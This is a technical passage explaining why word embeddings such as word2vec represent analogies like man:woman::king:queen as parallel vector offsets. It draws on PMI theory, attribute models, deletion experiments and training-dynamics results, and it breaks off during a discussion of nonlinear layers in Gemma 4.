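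The experiments support csPMI as a rough guide. Across the 14 categories of the Google analogy set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. Common capitals had the lowest variance (0.35) and an accuracy of 95.4%, while currencies had the highest variance (4.01) and an accuracy of 9.2%. The family category fits this trend less well. Its variance of 2.90 was the fifth highest, close to that of opposites such as possible/impossible, but its accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 55.4% for opposites. For random pairs of words, csPMI had a correlation of only about 0.5 with squared distance, so it explained about a quarter of the variation, whereas the theorem predicts that it explains all of it.

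The frequency with which paired words co-occur may explain some of this. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec's dot products are closest to the theoretical values for pairs that co-occur often, because the loss penalises errors on those pairs more. The median family pair co-occurred 1,855 times in Wikipedia, compared with 49 times for opposites and 19 for currencies. This would help family terms even if their statistics met the conditions no better than those of other categories.

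### Splitting the error into parts

*Analogies Explained* doesn't require an exact match. For each context word, it writes

PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) − PMI(woman, c) + PMI(man, c)

as a sum of error terms. The paraphrase error is

log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)],

where p(c | queen, man) is the probability of finding c where "queen" and "man" both appear. The other four terms measure how far "king" depends on "woman", and "queen" on "man", overall and in the presence of c. If the two pairs are dependent to a similar degree, these terms largely cancel, so the words needn't be independent for the analogy to work.

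The terms add up to the same error as in the ratio argument. In the example where "she" was too rare near "queen", that total is log 2 − log 4, or −0.69. The total can be calculated from counts of word pairs, but the separate terms require counts of three words together, such as "queen", "man" and "she", which are much scarcer. This makes the theory hard to test on rare words. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that *Analogies Explained* offers no systematic evidence that the mapping holds in practice, and its worked illustration covers only "king" and "queen" in one small collection of text.

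The theory also shows that offsets can be parallel even when the ratios don't match. Compressing an embedding removes some directions, and large errors may lie in those directions. The offsets can then look equal even though the contexts of the two pairs differ.

### Why real embeddings can't match the table exactly

All the exact results require far more dimensions than people use. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the full PMI table had about 36 billion entries. Their largest embedding had 1,000 dimensions, which left about 380 million numbers to reproduce those entries.

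They also measured how far training fell short of the best possible loss. With five fakes per real pair, the gap was 39.3% at 100 dimensions, 36.0% at 500 and 7.1% at 1,000. An argument that begins with w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k is therefore about a target that typical embeddings miss by a wide margin.

For many pairs, the target itself is not a finite number. If "beard" never appears near "aunt" in the text, their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity, and the ratio for aunt/uncle is zero. Pennington and colleagues estimate that 75–95% of the counts in a typical table are zero. Word2vec can keep lowering its loss on such a pair by making the dot product ever more negative, so training never reaches the minimum that Levy and Goldberg calculated. *Analogies Explained* assumes that the text is large enough for all relevant counts to be above zero.

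A common remedy is to replace every negative PMI, including minus infinity, with zero. This can break the equality that the ratio argument relies on. In the first example, the PMI between "king" and "she" would change from −0.69 to 0. The queen/king difference would then drop from 1.39 to 0.69, while the woman/man difference would stay at 1.39, even though both ratios are still 4.

Levy and Goldberg tested long, uncompressed vectors of this kind, after subtracting log k. The vectors' loss was within 0.0001% of the best possible value, far closer than any word2vec embedding came. On the Google analogy set, the best version of these vectors did slightly better than the best version of word2vec, with 65.5% against 61.9%. On grammatical analogies they did much worse, with 46.6% against 62.7%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec does better there because it gives more weight to frequent pairs.

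In their earlier experiments, the uncompressed vectors also scored lower than word2vec on family questions. If parallel gender offsets came only from reproducing the table accurately, word2vec's less accurate vectors shouldn't have scored higher.

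## Why the direction survives few dimensions, noise and missing pairs

Embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole co-occurrence table, but the best low-dimensional vectors keep its strongest patterns. Gender offsets survive if gender is one of those patterns. Korchinski and colleagues' model shows how this can happen and why adding dimensions sometimes makes the offsets less parallel.

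### Words as lists of attributes

In the model, a word is just a list of two-way attributes, such as feminine or masculine, and royal or not royal. Each attribute has the value +1 or −1, so d attributes allow 2ᵈ different words, and the model at first assumes that all of them exist. Each attribute also has a strength s between 0 and 1. If half of all words have the attribute, it multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s when they agree on it, and by 1 − s when they differ. The ratio

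M(i, j) = p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)),

whose logarithm is PMI, is the product of these factors over all the attributes.

The factors must be uneven for rarer attributes, or the probabilities wouldn't add up. If a fifth of the words in a text were royal and the strength were 0.8, two royal words would co-occur 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, a royal and an ordinary word 0.8 times as often, and two ordinary words 1.05 times as often.

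The model's crucial assumption is that the factor for gender is the same whether or not a word is royal. This makes the ratio argument's condition hold exactly, so the model doesn't explain why real text should come close to meeting it. But the model can be used to calculate what happens to the offsets when the embedding has few dimensions or the table has noise or missing pairs.

### Four words in three and four dimensions

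Suppose gender has a strength of 0.5 and royalty a strength of 0.8. "Man" and "woman" agree on royalty but differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The whole table M is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| woman | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| king | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| queen | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

It splits into four patterns (eigenvectors):

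| Pattern | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue | Size of coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 4 | 1 |
| Royalty | − | − | + | + | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| Gender | − | + | − | + | 2 | 0.71 |
| Gender × royalty | + | − | − | + | 1.6 | 0.63 |

For example, adding the entries in the "queen" row of M with the signs of the gender pattern gives −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.9 + 2.7 = 2, the eigenvalue. Each word's coordinate on a pattern is half the square root of the eigenvalue, with the sign shown.

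An embedding with two dimensions keeps only the constant and royalty, so "man" and "woman" have the same vector. A third dimension adds gender, and both gender offsets are then (0, 0, 1.41). The fourth adds the interaction term, the same kind of mismatch that can arise in the kinship grid. The offsets become

woman − man = (0, 0, 1.41, −1.26) and queen − king = (0, 0, 1.41, 1.26),

and their cosine falls from 1 to (2 − 1.6)/(2 + 1.6), or 0.11.

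With four dimensions, the dot products reproduce M perfectly, but the analogy fails because the point king + woman − man is closer to "king" (distance 1.90) than to "queen" (2.53). The three-dimensional embedding reproduces M less accurately but gets the analogy exactly right.

In this example the final cosine equals (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the strength of royalty, and the strength of gender cancels out. If royalty had a strength of only 0.1, the cosine would still be 0.82 with all four dimensions. The interaction therefore lowers the cosine most when the other attribute strongly affects which words appear together.

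### How the logarithm removes the interaction

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log M has a separate term for each attribute. Write a and b for the values of one attribute in two words. The product ab is 1 if the words agree and −1 if they differ, which means that

log(factor) = δ + γab, where γ = ½ log [(1 + s)/(1 − s)]

and δ is the average of log(1 + s) and log(1 − s). In the example, γ is 0.55 for gender and 1.10 for royalty. With g for a word's gender and r now for its royalty,

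log M(i, j) = constant + 0.55 gᵢgⱼ + 1.10 rᵢrⱼ.

No term combines gender with royalty. The table already shows this, since 2.7 × 0.1 equals 0.9 × 0.3.

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors of the form (0.74g, 1.05r), because 0.74² is 0.55 and 1.05² is 1.10. This puts "man" at (−0.74, −1.05), "woman" at (0.74, −1.05), "king" at (−0.74, 1.05) and "queen" at (0.74, 1.05). Both gender offsets are (1.48, 0). The constant doesn't affect the offsets, because it is the same for every pair of words.

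If an attribute is rarer than its opposite, the formula gains a term proportional to a + b. This term changes the offset's length, but the offset still doesn't depend on the other attributes. With d attributes, log M therefore has at most d + 1 patterns, while M can have 2ᵈ.

The extra patterns in M can also displace real attributes. In the balanced case, the eigenvalue of an interaction is proportional to the product of its attributes' strengths. Two attributes with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 have an interaction of 0.56, which outranks a third attribute with a strength of 0.5. An embedding built from M would include that interaction before the third attribute, so no choice of dimension would give all the attributes without any interactions.

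### Accuracy by dimension on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings calculated from Wikipedia co-occurrences for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They used the Google analogy questions and varied the number of dimensions. Accuracy began to rise at low dimensions, at different points for different categories. Embeddings built from log M did better than those built from M, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimensions. (Before taking logarithms, they added 0.01 to every ratio, so a pair that never co-occurred got about −4.6 instead of minus infinity.)

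They also simulated texts with eight attributes and 256 words. With log M, accuracy was perfect from eight dimensions upwards, whatever the strengths of the attributes. With M, perfect accuracy required nearly equal strengths and a number of dimensions such as nine, which leaves room for the constant and the eight attributes but no interactions. When the strengths varied widely, as the eigenvalues suggest they do in Wikipedia, accuracy with M fell again as more dimensions brought in interactions.

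Compression may have helped word2vec beat the long, uncompressed vectors on family questions by discarding interactions and chance patterns in the text. However, the uncompressed vectors also had their negative values set to zero, which could explain some of the difference.

### Noise and missing words

An attribute's eigenvalue in log M grows in proportion to the number of words, because every word contributes to it. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so the eigenvalues they produce grow only with the square root of that number. Suppose a vocabulary has 4,096 words and the errors in log M have a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error multiplies or divides a ratio by about 2.7. The largest eigenvalue from noise is then about 2 × √4,096, or 128, while gender's eigenvalue in the example would be 4,096 × 0.55, or about 2,250.

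In the simulations of Korchinski and colleagues, embeddings built from log M remained highly accurate with errors of about this size, even though the vocabulary was much smaller. Accuracy dropped only when they added many more dimensions. Each dimension beyond those that encode the attributes adds a little noise, and the total eventually becomes comparable to the signal from one attribute. This happens at a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the square root of the vocabulary size divided by the standard deviation of the errors.

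However, these errors were independent, and independent errors are the easiest to average out. An irregularity that affects many words in the same way, such as a large block of articles about monarchs, would produce a strong pattern of its own.

Real languages also lack words for most combinations of attributes. To imitate this, Korchinski and colleagues took a model with 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of its 4,096 words, and added some noise. Dropping the other words removed about 98% of the table of word pairs. Accuracy could still be excellent with 12 or more dimensions. The attribute patterns survive because the remaining 600 or so words contain nearly every combination of any two attributes. The theory requires only many more words than attributes.

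Real gaps aren't random, though. Royal words, for instance, nearly all refer to people. Such gaps can merge two attributes into one strong pattern and leave the difference between them in a weak one, which noise can more easily obscure. Without noise, the offsets in log M would be just as parallel, since every vector would still be a sum of attribute terms.

### Deleting the sentences where partners meet

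If gender is a pattern across the whole vocabulary, "aunt" should get its feminine coordinate from all the words around it, and sentences that also mention "uncle" should matter little. *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) tested this by deleting sentences that contained both words of a pair. Its main corpus was UMBC, a 3-billion-word collection of web paragraphs. In UMBC, "man" and "woman" appear in the same sentence 36,189 times, and "king" and "queen" 5,498 times.

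For each relation, they made four altered versions of the text:

1. Pairs removed: they deleted every sentence containing both members of a pair, such as "uncle" and "aunt".
2. Pairs replaced: they deleted the same sentences, but added two new ones for each, with one member of the pair in each sentence. This kept the words about as frequent as before.
3. Any two removed: they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as "uncle" and "queen".
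4. Any two replaced: they made the same deletions as in the third version, but added replacement sentences.

For the Google family category, the first version lost about 451,000 of roughly 106 million sentences, and the third lost 2.8 million. They then trained word2vec on each version with 300 dimensions. Most of the tests used CBOW, the form of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. They repeated some of the tests with skip-gram and with Wikipedia. These are the percentages of gender questions answered correctly, with a dash where they didn't run the test:

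| Training | Questions | Original text | Pairs removed | Pairs replaced | Any two removed | Any two replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBOW, UMBC | Google family | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| CBOW, UMBC | BATS male–female | 48.0 | 42.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 40.0 |
| Skip-gram, UMBC | Google family | 82.0 | – | 67.2 | – | 63.2 |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | Google family | 78.1 | 73.3 | – | 72.3 | – |
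| CBOW, Wikipedia | BATS male–female | 51.8 | 47.4 | – | 46.5 | – |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | Google family | 71.2 | 61.5 | – | 59.1 | – |

The gender offset doesn't depend on partners appearing together. Even in the worst case, the program answered 59.1% of the family questions correctly, though each answer had to be one exact word from the whole vocabulary. When the program missed, the right word was usually close. With any two family words removed from UMBC, the right word was still among the ten best candidates 88.1% of the time.

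Sentences that mention both words of a pair do help with family words. Chiang and colleagues describe the overall loss from removing them as marginal, but the loss for family words was larger. CBOW's accuracy on UMBC fell by 21 percentage points under the strictest deletion, almost a quarter of its correct answers, and skip-gram's fell by 15 points when pairs were only replaced. Accuracy also tended to fall more on questions whose pairs had often appeared together, relative to the frequency of the words. This correlation was 0.315 for family words, the highest of the six Google categories they tested.

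Part of the loss under the strict deletion probably comes from removing the sentences in which "aunt" appears with "she", which the ratio argument relies on. This version removed them because the Google family list includes "she" and "her".

The results also count against taking the csPMI condition of Ethayarajh and colleagues too literally. It ties the distance between "king" and "queen" to how often the words co-occur. If they never co-occur, the formula puts them infinitely far apart, yet the analogies mostly survived.

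Chiang and colleagues suggest that word2vec learns features of each word separately, so "Madrid" can resemble other capitals even if it never appears next to "Spain". In the attribute model, which makes this idea precise, each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone. With 4,096 words, such pairs account for one in every 4,096 entries in the table. Resetting all these entries to the level expected by chance changes the table too little to disturb the strong attribute patterns.

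This works even in the four-word example, where the partners' entries make up a quarter of the table. Resetting the ratios for man/woman and king/queen from 0.9 to 1 changes the gender coordinates in the log M embedding from ±0.74 to ±0.72, and the royalty coordinates from ±1.05 to ±1.06. The two gender offsets still equal each other, because the change is the same for both pairs.

Chiang and colleagues left open whether embeddings calculated directly from a PMI table would behave the same way. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia by erasing the co-occurrences between partner words in each analogy category, and accuracy fell very little. But in their simulations, erasing the pairs added weak, noisy patterns, which reduced accuracy once the embedding had enough dimensions to include them.

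### Words with several senses and attributes that interact

A word with several senses can break the independence assumption, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge with the example of "bank". "Queen" is another example. In the four-word table, its royal sense is three times as strongly associated with feminine words as with masculine ones, both among royal words (2.7 against 0.9) and among ordinary ones (0.3 against 0.1).

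Now suppose that half the uses of "queen" refer to bees, and that this sense co-occurs with all these words at the rate expected by chance, giving a ratio of 1. Each ratio for "queen" is then the average of the ratios for its two senses. With royal words the ratios become 1.85 and 0.95, so "queen" still looks clearly feminine. With ordinary words they become 0.65 and 0.55, and most of the difference disappears. Gender now has a different effect in royal and ordinary contexts, and taking the logarithm no longer removes the interaction.

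Attributes can also interact when every word has only one sense. If gender affected the contexts of royal words only half as strongly as those of other words, "king" and "queen" might have gender coordinates of ±0.37 instead of ±0.74. Their offset would still be parallel to the one from "man" to "woman", but only half as long. If some context words, such as "consort", distinguished gender only among royal words, the king-to-queen offset could also point in a partly different direction.

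### Neutral words and hierarchies

Most words are neither masculine nor feminine, so Korchinski and colleagues extend the model with a third, neutral value for words such as "table". This adds a pattern that separates neutral words from gendered ones and is perpendicular to the contrast between masculine and feminine. Partners such as "uncle" and "aunt" have the same coordinate on the new pattern, so it doesn't affect their offset.

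Hierarchies are a different problem because some distinctions exist only within one branch. For example, the distinction between birds and fish applies to animals but not to plants. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied such cases with WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of others. They found that words closer together in its tree co-occur more often on average, and that this association falls roughly exponentially with distance.

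If co-occurrence depends only on that distance, swapping two matching branches leaves the table unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that the strongest patterns then separate broad branches, followed by weaker patterns that separate finer ones. In their example, one pattern separates animals from plants, and two weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in word2vec embeddings for many parts of WordNet.

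In such a tree, the offset from "bird" to "fish" is perpendicular to the one from "flower" to "tree", although both connect neighbouring branches. Gender offsets can be parallel because the same distinction applies to relatives, monarchs and actors.

### Why months form a circle

Other concepts have a regular geometry but no single direction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of association between two months in Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. January and February are about as closely associated as July and August, or December and January.

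Each row of the months' table is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns of such a table are waves around the year. The strongest after the constant are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle in twelve months. They have equal eigenvalues, so month number m lies at

(A cos 30m°, A sin 30m°),

which traces a circle with radius A. Weaker patterns with two or more cycles a year bend this circle in further dimensions.

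On the circle, the step to the next month turns by 30 degrees each time. The offset from January to February has a cosine of 0.87 with the offset from February to March, 0 with the offset from April to May, and −1 with the offset from July to August. The twelve offsets add up to zero, so their average has no direction. A 30-degree rotation takes each month to the next, but no single offset does this for every month. Gender is the simplest case of the same mathematics. With two positions on the circle, the only non-constant pattern alternates between +1 and −1, so the circle collapses to a line.

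The circle also survives missing pairs. Karkada and colleagues reset the co-occurrences between all months to the level expected by chance, and the months still appeared in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary. They left "May" out when fitting the circle because its use as a verb distorts its vector. The order comes from seasonal words, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". The circle reappeared in a table of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, even though the table had no information about which months occur together. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

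## What gradient descent contributes, and the order in which directions form

Korchinski and colleagues calculated their embeddings directly from a co-occurrence table, whereas word2vec starts with random vectors and adjusts them in many small steps. Its gender direction could therefore depend on the path of training as well as on the text. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) calculates this path for a close approximation of word2vec.

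### The word2vec loss near zero

Training usually starts with short vectors, so all the dot products are close to zero. Write x for the dot product of two word vectors. The loss for a real pair is −log σ(x), and near zero a parabola fits this curve well:

−log σ(x) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8.

At x = 1 the parabola gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. At x = 2 the fit is poor, since the parabola gives 0.193 and the true loss is 0.127. For a fake pair, the x/2 term changes sign.

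Now add up all the pairs that consist of the same two words. Let P be their share of the real pairs and Q the share expected by chance, and suppose training uses one fake pair for every real one. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, the total is

(P + Q) x²/4 − (P − Q) x.

Completing the square turns this into

[(P + Q)/4] (x − M*)² + constant, where M* = (P − Q) / [½(P + Q)].

The loss is therefore smallest when every dot product equals the corresponding entry of a target table, M*. (The asterisk distinguishes it from M, the table of ratios P/Q.)

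The factor (P + Q)/4 gives common pairs more weight. Karkada and colleagues remove it by dividing each pair's contribution by P + Q, which resembles word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of frequent words. Every entry of M* then counts equally, and minimising the loss means finding the d-dimensional vectors whose dot products come closest to M* in total squared error. The best solution consists of the d strongest patterns of M*.

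M* is close to PMI for words that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but it never goes below −2 or above 2:

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | M* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times as often | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Half as often | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| A thousandth as often | −6.91 | −2.00 |
| Never | minus infinity | −2 |

### One pattern at a time

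If the vectors already line up with the patterns of M*, each pattern grows independently of the others. Write λ for a pattern's eigenvalue and u for how much the words vary along that pattern. With very small training steps, u grows at the rate

u(λ − u).

While u is small, it grows like money at compound interest, with λ as the interest rate. It levels off as it approaches λ. A pattern that starts at s² gets halfway to its final value at time

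(1/λ) ln(λ/s²),

in units that depend on the size of the training steps.

Suppose s² is 0.0001. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 reaches half its final value at time 1.15, and one with an eigenvalue of 2 does so at time 4.95. At time 1.15, the weaker pattern has grown only from 0.0001 to 0.001, so the vectors hardly reflect it. Smaller starting values widen the gap between these times. With s² at 0.00000001, the times become 2.07 and 9.56, although each pattern still takes as long to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value.

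The four-word table for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" shows how this affects gender. Converting its ratios to M* gives eigenvalues of 3.53 for royalty, 1.58 for gender and 0.46 for the interaction between them. With s² at 0.0001, these directions reach half their final sizes at times 2.97, 6.11 and 18.2. At time 10, gender has nearly finished growing and the interaction has barely started, so the two gender offsets have a cosine of 0.99. If training continues long enough, the interaction also finishes growing and the cosine falls to 0.55. M* therefore reduces the interaction but, unlike the logarithm, does not remove it entirely.

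Stopping training early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions, because both leave out the weakest patterns. Karkada and colleagues therefore study training by comparing fully trained embeddings with different numbers of dimensions.

Gradient descent also ends with the strongest patterns because only they are stable. Suppose an embedding has only one dimension, which holds a pattern with an eigenvalue of 2. The vectors would stay there if nothing disturbed them, but even a tiny component along a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 grows and eventually displaces the weaker pattern.

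### Earlier work on linear networks

This growth law comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies simple neural networks that multiply their input by one matrix and the result by another. Such a network can represent only what a single matrix could, yet its training alternates between long plateaus and sudden improvements. The data can be split into patterns that link inputs to outputs, and the time the network takes to learn each pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength.

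The exact solution requires uncorrelated input features with equal variance, and starting weights that already keep the patterns separate. In simulations, small random weights gave similar curves. A network with a nonlinear layer did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

Their simulated data described 32 items at the ends of a branching tree, and the networks learned broad distinctions before fine ones. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, describes later work that used linear networks to reproduce how children first learn broad categories and then divide them. Given the order of strength that Nava and Wyart found among WordNet's branches, word2vec should likewise separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

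Karkada and colleagues avoid the assumptions about the data, but they make four others:

1. The parabola replaces the true loss.
2. Every pair of words has equal weight.
3. The vectors start very small.
4. Training uses the whole text at every step, and the steps are tiny.

They also use one vector for a word in both of its roles, which rules out patterns with negative eigenvalues. This restriction matters little in an embedding with few dimensions. In their Wikipedia data, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M* were zero or positive, and an embedding with 200 dimensions uses only the strongest 200.

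Real training starts from random vectors, which don't line up with the patterns. Karkada and colleagues argue that this initial misalignment stops mattering as the starting values approach zero, because the vectors align with the patterns while still tiny. Their derivation discards some small terms, and they leave a complete proof for later.

In the paper's experiments, word2vec followed the predicted course well even with its usual, larger starting values. Replacing the loss with the parabola hardly changed how the patterns grew. The equal weighting mattered more because it produced the clean separation between steps. In ordinary word2vec, the patterns mix slightly as they grow.

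### The same structure without gradient descent

To test how well M* describes word2vec, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. They also calculated embeddings directly from three tables, without any gradient descent, by keeping each table's strongest patterns. The last two columns show how closely the similarities between word vectors follow human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

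| Method | Google analogies | MEN ratings | WordSim353 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximated loss, trained by gradient descent | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Direct factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Direct factorisation of M* comes within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies, so they don't need gradient descent. The factorisation took about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop graphics card, while training the embeddings it was compared with took 12 hours. The vocabulary covered only 53% of the word pairs in the Google set. The scores combine all the set's categories, so they don't show how well each method handles gender.

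PMI does badly because squared error gives large entries much more influence than small ones, and word pairs that almost never co-occur have large negative entries. A pair that co-occurs a thousandth as often as expected has a squared PMI of 47.7, about 25 times that of a pair that co-occurs four times as often as expected. In M*, its squared entry is less than three times as large. Factorising PMI therefore uses up the limited dimensions on rare pairs. Positive PMI avoids this by setting all negative entries to zero, but that also discards information about which words co-occur less often than expected. This reduces performance slightly on similarity ratings and greatly on analogies.

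In the same comparison, factorising M* gives every pair equal weight and does almost as well as word2vec, so the choice of table seems to matter more than the weighting. This also counts against Levy and Goldberg's suggestion that word2vec's lead on analogies comes from giving frequent pairs more weight.

With unlimited dimensions, word2vec's target is PMI, but the best 200-dimensional approximation of PMI is a poor predictor of the embeddings that training produces. Karkada and colleagues explain that the loss is almost flat over a wide region around the PMI solution, so training that starts near zero stops far from it. Gradient descent therefore helps determine which low-dimensional solution word2vec reaches, even though the structure behind the analogies is already in the text's statistics.

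### Signal and noise in a relation's offset

Gender is a single pattern in the four-word table, but the strongest patterns in Wikipedia are mostly topics. The words closest to word2vec's first pattern are names such as "Jones" and "Scott", which suggests that its topic is biography. The second pattern concerns government and the third geography, and later ones include warfare and Britain. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words no longer have an obvious theme.

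Karkada and colleagues found that each relation's offset comes mostly from a handful of strong patterns, rather than from a single pattern or a random mixture. Their main example is verb tense, as in "went" and "going", where many of the contributing patterns concern history or change over time.

The same probably holds for gender, because eigenvectors are always perpendicular to each other, whereas human concepts overlap. If women appear more often in articles about the arts and less often in articles about war, the patterns for both topics will contribute to the offset from "man" to "woman". This offset can still be the same for every male-female word pair, giving a single gender direction, but that direction forms in several steps because it combines several patterns.

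To measure how much of the offset the pairs share, Karkada and colleagues collected about 30 offsets for each relation and calculated their principal components. One component was much stronger than the rest and closely matched the average offset. The others were about as strong as expected from random vectors, so each offset looks like a shared direction plus noise. The ratio of the strongest component's strength to the average component's strength measures the signal relative to the noise.

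As the embedding gained dimensions, this ratio rose and then fell. An invented example shows why. Suppose the part that all the offsets share has a squared length of 1, spread equally over patterns 11 to 20. Every pattern also adds a random part with a squared length of 0.02 to each offset. The average cosine between offsets is then roughly the shared squared length divided by the total:

| Patterns in the embedding | Shared part | Random part | Average cosine |
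| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

The first ten patterns contain no information about the relation, the next ten contain all of it, and the remaining 180 add only noise. Training adds patterns in order of strength, so the offsets should also become more parallel and then less parallel as training continues.

Relations with a higher peak ratio had higher analogy scores, but accuracy often stayed high after the ratio had fallen. In the question that leads from "Japan" to "Tokyo", extra dimensions move the predicted point further from "Tokyo", but they also move it further from other words, so "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word. This helps explain why Korchinski and colleagues saw accuracy level off in high dimensions instead of dropping.

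### Parallelism over the course of training

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) track the cosine between offsets directly. Earlier theories predicted that it would reach 1 by the end of training, but in real networks it often rises, then falls and settles well below 1.

Their basic model is a linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues studied. Its inputs and targets depend on two attributes with two values each. They use shape and colour, but gender and royalty would fit the same equations. The network turns each input into a hidden vector, its internal representation, and calculates its output from that. The cosine is between the offset from circle to square among red objects and the same offset among blue ones. For gender, it would be between woman − man and queen − king.

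Three assumptions make the model solvable:

1. The output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden vectors, as if they learned much faster than the other weights.
2. The two values of each attribute play symmetric roles.
3. The effects of shape, colour and their interaction are perpendicular to each other, in the inputs and in the targets.

The interaction ratio is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the attribute itself. The inputs have one such ratio and the targets have another. If r is the square root of their product, the final cosine is

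(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With ratios of 0.5 for the inputs and 0.08 for the targets, r is √0.04, or 0.2. The final cosine is 0.67, which is between the cosines of the inputs (0.33) and the targets (0.85). If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final cosine is exactly 1.

The square root comes from late in training, when the strength of an attribute or interaction in the hidden vectors grows as the square root of its strength in the inputs, times its strength in the targets, times the elapsed time. Dividing the interaction's strength by the attribute's strength cancels the time and leaves r.

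A word embedding gives each word its own input, so the inputs don't encode that "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen". The two input offsets are perpendicular and the input ratio is 1. Under this theory, any parallelism must come from the targets. If the target ratio were 0.08, the final cosine would be 0.56.

### Starting size and depth

Early in training, the attribute and the interaction both grow exponentially, at rates proportional to their strength in the inputs times their strength in the targets. In the example with ratios of 0.5 and 0.08, the attribute's growth rate is therefore 25 times the interaction's. If both start very small, the attribute is fully visible long before the interaction appears, and the cosine overshoots its final value.

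The equations of Yang and colleagues show how long this can last. Suppose the attribute and the interaction both start at a strength of 0.000001, in the theory's units. By the time the attribute reaches 1, the interaction has only doubled to about 0.000002, and the cosine is practically 1. The cosine is still 0.93 after training for 25 times as long, and after 130 times as long it is 0.73 and still falling slowly towards 0.67. If both instead start at a strength of 1, the cosine never rises above about 0.73.

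A network with very small starting weights can therefore appear to have a perfectly consistent direction for as long as anyone trains it, even if the theory's final cosine is much lower, because that final value assumes endless training.

The deeper the network, the more r depends on the targets rather than the inputs. With L hidden layers, r is the input ratio to the power 1/(L + 1), times the target ratio to the power L/(L + 1). For one hidden layer, this is again the square root of their product. In the example, the final cosine would be 0.78 with three hidden layers and 0.82 with nine, approaching the targets' 0.85. Depth raises the cosine here only because the targets are more parallel than the inputs, and would lower it if they were less parallel. The formula assumes that each attribute grows equally in every layer.

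Yang and colleagues tested these predictions in small image-recognition networks that don't meet the model's assumptions. The images showed red and blue cubes and spheres against varying backgrounds. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the highest cosine reached in training, and deeper networks ended with a higher cosine. Within a network, the cosine rose from earlier to later layers. These results support the direction of the effects, but not the exact formulas.

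### Nonlinear layers and Gemma 4

Most neural networks also apply a nonlinear function to each number, and this can bend offsets that were parallel. The most common example, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose two units have these values:

| Word | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man | (−0.5, −2) | (0, 0) |
| woman | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0) |
| king | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| queen | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) |

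Before ReLU, both gender offsets are (1, 1). Afterwards they are (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71.

Yang and colleagues prove that, in infinitely wide networks with two layers of weights, two families of activation functions, one related to ReLU and the other S-shaped, never increase the size of the cosine and usually reduce it. With ReLU, the cosine at the end of training depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and even targets without any interaction no longer guarantee a cosine of 1. Networks with the S-shaped function behave more like linear ones.

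They looked for the same weakening in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google. They tested translation, not gender, using 18 directions such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each, such as "man" and *hombre*. They compared the model's final internal vectors with those from an altered version, in which they had replaced the last layer's nonlinear function with a linear one.

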